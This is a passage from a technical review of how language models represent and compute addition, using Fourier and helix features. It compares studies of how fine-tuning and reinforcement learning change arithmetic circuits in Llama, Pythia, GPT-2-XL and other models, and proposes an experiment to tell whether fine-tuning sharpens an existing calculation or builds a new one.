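Neither side denies what the other observed. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but call this "only a partial view", because many other features and rules contribute to the answer. They also note that Zhou and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that the Clock "could be one method of an ensemble". For example, they note that models with one token per digit must need additional steps.

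Queloz and Beckmann describe language models in general as coalitions of parallel mechanisms, none of which has to be essential, so it would be unsurprising if the pretrained calculation were many rules of thumb. In fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the MLP layers can often supply the last digit when attention no longer does, which is the kind of redundancy we would expect from such a coalition.

The ablations of single rules do not show whether the model uses one algorithm or many rules of thumb. If a group of selective neurons produces a rotation, switching off some of them will mainly damage the sums that activate them, just as removing a rule would.

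A better test is whether the calculation covers all pairs of operands. For example, 15 + 93 and 25 + 83 have the same total and the same pair of last digits. A rotation on the circle of period 10 treats them identically, whereas a rule that covers only some operands may apply to one sum and not the other. If errors in the last digit depended on the particular operands even among sums with the same last digits and total, a single clean rotation would be a poor description of the calculation.

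Overall accuracy is less useful for telling one algorithm from many rules of thumb. GPT-J answered 80.5% of sums correctly in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test but only 23% in that of Nikankin and colleagues, which used operands up to 300 instead of 99 and prompts without instructions. Either difference could make a rotation less accurate, so the lower score doesn't establish that the model uses a set of rules that fails outside familiar cases.

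### What fine-tuning would change

If the pretrained model adds by rotation, fine-tuning could make the angles more accurate or strengthen the circles that the output depends on. Last-digit accuracy should then improve about equally for all pairs of addends with the same residues. In a model with a shared circuit like Llama's, training on plain sums might also improve the sums it computes to answer questions about months, though it could still make mistakes converting those sums to months.

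If the model relies on many rules, fine-tuning could make existing neurons respond more reliably, change how strongly they promote the right answers, or bring in others. The comparison of right and wrong answers in Llama makes the first two more likely. Accuracy could also improve most on sums whose existing rules were weak. Nikankin and colleagues are pessimistic about such repairs and suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Fine-tuned GPT-2-XL became almost perfect at addition without such changes, but only within a range that its training sums covered densely.

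Fine-tuning might instead replace the pretrained calculation, but the closest evidence from Nikankin and colleagues concerns pretraining. They examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000. The neurons that matched rules in the final model appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, those already present accounted for an average of 79% of all the rule neurons' contribution to performance. Switching off 25 neurons per layer with rules relevant to the problem brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign that the rules had displaced an earlier method.

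That continuity makes gradual adjustment more plausible than replacement. But the training text was of the same general kind throughout, and fine-tuning on only sums puts a different pressure on the network. The checkpoints also begin after the model had learned to calculate, so they don't show how its first successful method formed.

Because the calculation involves thousands of neurons, sharpening it and building a new one differ only in degree. Fine-tuning could keep most of the old rules, change their weights and add others. The method used on Pythia's checkpoints could measure how much a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL relies on the old rules, by testing how accurate it remains when only the neurons that implemented relevant rules before fine-tuning are active. The test would also have to include GPT-2-XL's attention layers, which the classification of MLP neurons leaves out.

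## What has been measured inside models before and after fine-tuning

No published study appears to have followed periodic number features in a model as it was fine-tuned on ordinary addition, but several come close. Todd and colleagues measured Fourier features in Llama before and after fine-tuning, on questions about months. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, probed a smaller Llama model for residues, but report results only from after it was fine-tuned on sums. Two other groups compared models before and after arithmetic fine-tuning, but tracked only components, not Fourier features. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, recorded which components the models used and how these were connected. Prakash and colleagues copied activations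 from fine-tuned models into the original one to find where an improvement arose.

### Cleaner circles in Llama

Todd and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. June is month 6, so the sum in this question is 6 + 4 = 10. The model correctly answered every question with a sum of 12 or less, but only 36.3% of all the questions. Todd and colleagues then trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable correction to the model's frozen weights, on the questions with sums up to 24. Overall accuracy rose to 71.9%.

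The circles were measured with linear probes, which were trained on plain sums to read the sine and cosine for each period and then applied to the month questions. At layer 18, where this model computes the sum, fine-tuning raised the fit to ideal circles (R²) by an average of 0.23 for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, but by only about 0.04 for other periods. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened the periods the model already used. It's harder to say whether the stronger circles caused the improvement in accuracy, because any repair that helps the model answer more questions correctly should also produce a cleaner sum at layer 18.

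The adapter's position is stronger evidence. It changed only the MLP in layer 3, so the neurons that compute the sum in layer 18 kept their pretrained weights. The adapter has about 440,000 parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion, and trained for 200 steps. Adapters in the first 14 or so layers also raised accuracy from 27.8% to 95–100% on questions with sums between 25 and 36, none of which were in the training set. Adapters in later layers barely helped. An adapter this small and this early in the model can hardly contain a new way of adding, and more likely gives the old one better inputs.

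Better inputs need not mean cleaner circles, however. When Todd and colleagues copied the fine-tuned model's circles for the starting month and the offset into the original model, accuracy went from 36.3% to 37.3%. A useful way to express such results is the share of the gain that a patch recovers:

share = (accuracy with patch − accuracy before) / (accuracy after − accuracy before)

Copying the operand circles recovered 1.0/35.6 of the gain, or about 3%. Copying random directions had just as little effect, while copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. Those 16 directions may include the sum itself or information that is not periodic. The layer where the circles are copied in may also matter, because Feucht and colleagues found that Llama combines the operands in the MLP of layer 18, and circles copied in after that layer would be too late to affect this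 step.

Todd and colleagues also trained an adapter without showing it any correct answers. The training objective was only to move the circles for the starting month and the offset closer to ideal circles, yet the model still reached 73.3% accuracy. As before, copying only those circles into the original model had almost no effect. The training must therefore have changed something else that the answers depend on.

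Their other task involved a helix. Llama had to break lines of text at a fixed width, which requires it to keep count of the characters in the current line. At layer 5, the count lies roughly on a helix, and removing the three main directions that contain it made the line breaks much worse. The results before and after training were:

| Model | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
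|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained only to improve the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the error but hardly changed the helix, and the model with the cleanest helix was not the most accurate. A better helix fit after training on addition would therefore be weak evidence about why a model became more accurate.

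### Connections that change under arithmetic fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues worked with arithmetic itself. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and studied Pythia most closely. The tasks were addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions. Pythia-1.4B is almost the same size as GPT-2-XL, which makes its accuracy on addition and subtraction interesting:

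| Numbers up to | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% |
| 200 | 24.9% | 90.5% |
| 300 | 18.3% | 79.2% |
| 400 | 12.2% | 75.3% |
| 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% |

A pretrained model of this size can evidently do some arithmetic, which weakens the objection that GPT-2-XL was too small to have learned any addition from text. The two models learned from different text, though, so the objection could still be right. Pythia also improved after training on few examples. Each range had 4,000 training problems, which is only a few percent of the possible problems with numbers up to 300. Pythia must have learned much of what it needed in pretraining, though this could have been a way to calculate or only a good way to represent numbers.

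To find circuits, Wang and colleagues treated each model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches another. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, and gave each edge the score

score = |(z_corrupted − z_clean) · g|

where z is the activation that passes along the edge. The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, averaged over five steps between the two prompts. An edge scores highly if its activation differs between the prompts and the difference matters for the output. They kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit.

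For most tasks, these circuits reproduced more than 80% of the full model's performance by the paper's measure, both before and after fine-tuning. For addition and subtraction, the figure before fine-tuning was 77.5%. A circuit can score this high by reproducing a poor model's mistakes, so the figure does not mean that the pretrained circuit adds correctly.

Wang and colleagues then measured how much the circuit changed between successive checkpoints. They counted the nodes or edges that had entered or left the circuit, divided by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged over the checkpoints. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. They changed more than nodes in all three models, whether fine-tuning updated adapters or all the weights, and OPT-6.7B, the largest model, changed most. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed little.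 Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing connections, and that earlier work had found more continuity because it chose tasks the models already did well.

New connections between existing components could mean either that fine-tuning reuses an old computation or that it creates a new one. Suppose an attention head brings the last digit of 93 to the final token, where an MLP receives it. If the MLP already computed the last digit of 15 + 93 before fine-tuning, fine-tuning could make a later layer respond more strongly to its output. If the MLP did not yet combine the two numbers, fine-tuning could train it to do so. In both cases, the circuit keeps the same components and gains an edge. An edge's score can also change when neither of its components has changed, because the gradient used to compute the score depends on everything later in the model.

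Part of the gap between nodes and edges also comes from how they are counted. If a component has 20 edges in the circuit and fine-tuning replaces 10 of them, half its edges have changed but the component remains in the circuit.

For addition and subtraction, the corrupted prompt changes the operation but keeps the numbers. The model reads from left to right, so the vector at the token 61 is the same in "61 + 45" and "61 − 45". An edge that carries only this number has no difference to score, so the method tends to leave out the number features whose reuse is in question. The circuits show where the choice between adding and subtracting affects the answer, but they show much less about how the model represents 61.

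### Copying activations between models

Prakash and colleagues devised the clearest method for testing reuse, which they call cross-model activation patching. They run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt, replace the outputs of selected attention heads in the original with those of the same heads in the fine-tuned model, and check whether the original gives better answers.

Two of the fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B were trained on arithmetic. Goat-7B was trained on synthetic arithmetic expressions with a low-rank adapter, and FLoat-7B was trained on the same data without one. Vicuna-7B, which was trained on conversations, hardly improved on the test task, which was to remember which of seven boxes contains which object. Because the task wasn't arithmetic, the result applies to addition only by analogy.

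In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads carry out this task. Some find the position of the right object in the text, others pass that position on, and the rest use it to fetch the object. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, it gained the full improvement. Copying the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially.

The patch's success shows that the original model can use the fine-tuned model's activations. It would have failed if the two models had encoded the same information in different directions. The fetching heads come at the end of the process and their output encodes the right object, so copying that output is close to copying the answer. Copying the position has a smaller effect, but it is better evidence that the old mechanism works with improved inputs, because the position still has to pass through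 Llama-7B's own fetching heads. An experiment on addition would have the same problem if it copied the output of the last few layers, since this would restore the right sum however the model had computed it.

Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models separately and found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Fine-tuning can therefore add many heads to a mechanism without changing how it works, so we can't tell whether a mechanism has changed just by counting new components.

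*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a result closer to the one for Llama's circles. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to copy them. The paper identifies a small set of internal features related to arithmetic reasoning. Removing them greatly reduced mathematical accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small fraction of the gain from training. A model can therefore depend on features that are not what training improved.

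The same paper includes a behavioural test on 29 word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, which suggests that training mainly made existing abilities more reliable. This test would be misleading for single-token sums, because a model that guessed evenly among 20 neighbouring numbers, one of them correct, would give the right answer at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time.

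*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) compares several model families before and after reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. It reports stronger and more varied internal activity after training, which could result from refining an existing calculation or learning a new one.

### Residues in a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B

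Barman and colleagues ask whether a model that adds correctly within its training range has learned a rule that extends beyond it. Their question draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that any finite record of how people have used "plus" fits many different rules. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-1B on 50,000 sums with operands of up to 15 digits, then probed it on 12,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, holding out a quarter for testing.

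They read the vector at the position where the answer begins, after "a+b=". Their probes predict the sine and cosine for a given period, then choose the nearest residue. They compared plain fine-tuning with an auxiliary method that adds a Fourier code to the embeddings of number tokens and trains the hidden states to encode digits, columns and carries:

| Residue | Guessing | Plain fine-tuning | Auxiliary method |
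|---|---|---|---|
| a mod 10 | 10% | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| b mod 10 | 10% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| (a + b) mod 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100.0% |
| (a + b) mod 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
| (a + b) mod 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| (a + b) mod 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

After plain fine-tuning, a linear probe can easily read the last digits of both operands, but it finds almost no trace of the last digit of their sum. The operands' last digits determine that digit, but a linear probe cannot compute it from them if the model stores them separately. For example, suppose the model stores the parity of operand a along one direction and the parity of operand b along another. The four combinations then form the corners of a square, with the even sums at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the even sums from the odd ones. Longer periods have the same problem, so a probe can find the circle for the sum only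 if the network has already combined the operands.

The plain model's scores are what we would expect at a layer where attention has brought in both operands but the MLPs have barely begun to combine them. Barman and colleagues do not state which layer they probed. In the larger Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer accurately only from the middle layers onwards, so a probe of that model's early layers would also miss the answer.

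The model's accuracy is another reason to suspect the choice of layer. It answered 94.44% of sums within its training range correctly. When a sum is below 1,000, the answer is one token, so the model has to compute the last digit at the probed position. About half the probed pairs have larger sums, and for those Llama's tokenizer would split an answer such as 1,234 into 123 and 4, so the model can compute the last digit later. A probe that read the last digit correctly for all the smaller sums and guessed on the rest would still score about 55%. The measured 12.7% is therefore probably low because the layer is too early, or because the digit is stored in a form that a linear probe cannot read, rather than because the model never computes it.

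The table also has no row for the model before fine-tuning, so we cannot conclude from the low scores that fine-tuning failed to build the residues of the sum, or from the high operand scores that the model inherited the residues of the operands. The auxiliary method is poor evidence about ordinary fine-tuning too, because it supplies periodic features and explicitly trains the model to represent numerical structure.

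What the comparison does show is that readable residues are not enough for general addition. Accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers:

| Operand length | Plain fine-tuning | Auxiliary method |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 digits | 94.44% | 97.69% |
| 16–17 digits | 0.10% | 26.65% |
| 18–19 digits | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Longer numbers also make it harder to match each digit with the right column. Barman and colleagues added position markers that align the columns to Qwen3-0.6B's training on numbers of up to 20 digits, and accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer rose from zero to 34.20%. Part of the collapse therefore comes from misaligned digits, which was not a problem for GPT-2-XL because each of its numbers was a single token.

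Barman and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2-small on sums of up to six digits written as ordinary text, and it reached only 30.18% accuracy within that range. Accuracy rose to 99.50% when they replaced each number with a single Fourier-coded vector and added a separate decoder for the digits of the answer. The model's pretrained embeddings had supported perfect addition of single-token numbers in the frozen-embedding experiment, but they were evidently much less useful when the tokenizer split the numbers into pieces.

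*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares probes after supervised fine-tuning and after the full training process. The probes read carries with similar accuracy at both stages, with reported averages differing by at most 3.9 percentage points. No single probe reliably recovered the digit of the result at the end of the prompt, but these models write out their reasoning before answering, so they do not need the digit that early. Because both checkpoints come after supervised fine-tuning, the comparison does not show how fine-tuning changes the pretrained model.

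### An experiment that would separate the views

GPT-2-XL is the natural choice for an experiment to settle the dispute, which began with that model. An experimenter would repeat the original fine-tuning on sums up to 520, saving the model before the first update and after roughly 100, 1,000, 10,000 and all 86,000 updates. Each checkpoint would be tested on the same held-out sums, with and without four solved examples in the prompt, since the examples may help the pretrained model recognise the questions as addition. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

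At each checkpoint and layer, the experimenter would fit a helix for a and b at their own tokens and a helix for a + b at the last token, then test each fit on held-out numbers. The circles for the sum matter most, because a fit can recover the linear component from the sizes of a and b even if the model has not combined them, but it cannot recover the circles that way. The experimenter could also apply the fine-tuned model's helix directly to earlier checkpoints. If a new fit works there but the fine-tuned model's helix does not, the pretrained model represented the sum in different directions.

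Patching would then test whether the model uses the fitted helices. The experimenter would copy the operand helices, and separately the sum helix, from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one and calculate how much of the gain from fine-tuning each recovers. Because GPT-2-XL's output matrix is periodic, a copied sum helix might directly raise the model's score for 108, even if no later layer could use it. Kantamneni and Tegmark's method would separate this direct effect from indirect effects through later layers.

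The last part is the control suggested earlier, which removes only the last-digit residues from the embeddings and compares the result with a model that loses the same amount of power at unrelated periods. In GPT-2-XL, the experimenter would have to untie the input and output matrices and edit only the input matrix. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a precedent in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Keeping only five Fourier components of the MLP activations preserved the networks' solution, and removing those five lowered accuracy by about 99 percentage points.

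In one run the edited embeddings would stay frozen, and in another they could change during training. The two main views predict the following:

| Measurement | Fine-tuning sharpens an old calculation | Fine-tuning builds a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for a + b at the last token before fine-tuning | Present but noisy, and they affect the answer | Absent, although the operands' circles are present |
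| The same circles during fine-tuning | Grow cleaner in the same layers | Emerge from near zero as accuracy rises |
| Sum helix copied into the pretrained model | Recovers much of the gain through later layers | Recovers little through later layers |
| Residues removed, embeddings frozen | The old calculation breaks, and fine-tuning has to work around the loss | Learning is slow, as it is from random weights |
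| Residues removed, embeddings trainable | Residues return quickly, because later layers can already use them | Residues return slowly or not at all |

Under both views, removing the residues should hurt learning. If the model learned just as fast without them, both views would be wrong about the embeddings, and pretraining would have to help in some other way, such as by encoding size. The experimenter should probe the next few layers before concluding this, because an early MLP could learn to rebuild the residues from each number's vector, which would still be distinct.

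The tokenization view's main prediction is about networks trained from random weights, like those Fu and colleagues studied. The test suggested earlier, which compares ordinary with modular sums of single-token numbers, would also work for GPT-2-XL trained from scratch, with totals below 500 in one run and totals reduced modulo 500 in the other. Periods 2, 5 and 10 should appear only in the network trained on modular sums. If they appear in neither network, the next step would be to split the numbers into several tokens, because the view would then depend on the splitting.

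The results could also differ by period. The pretrained model might already compute the parity of a sum but not its last digit, or the last digit but not a precise size. Fine-tuning would then improve one part of the calculation and add another. The share of the gain that each patch recovers would show how much each part contributes.
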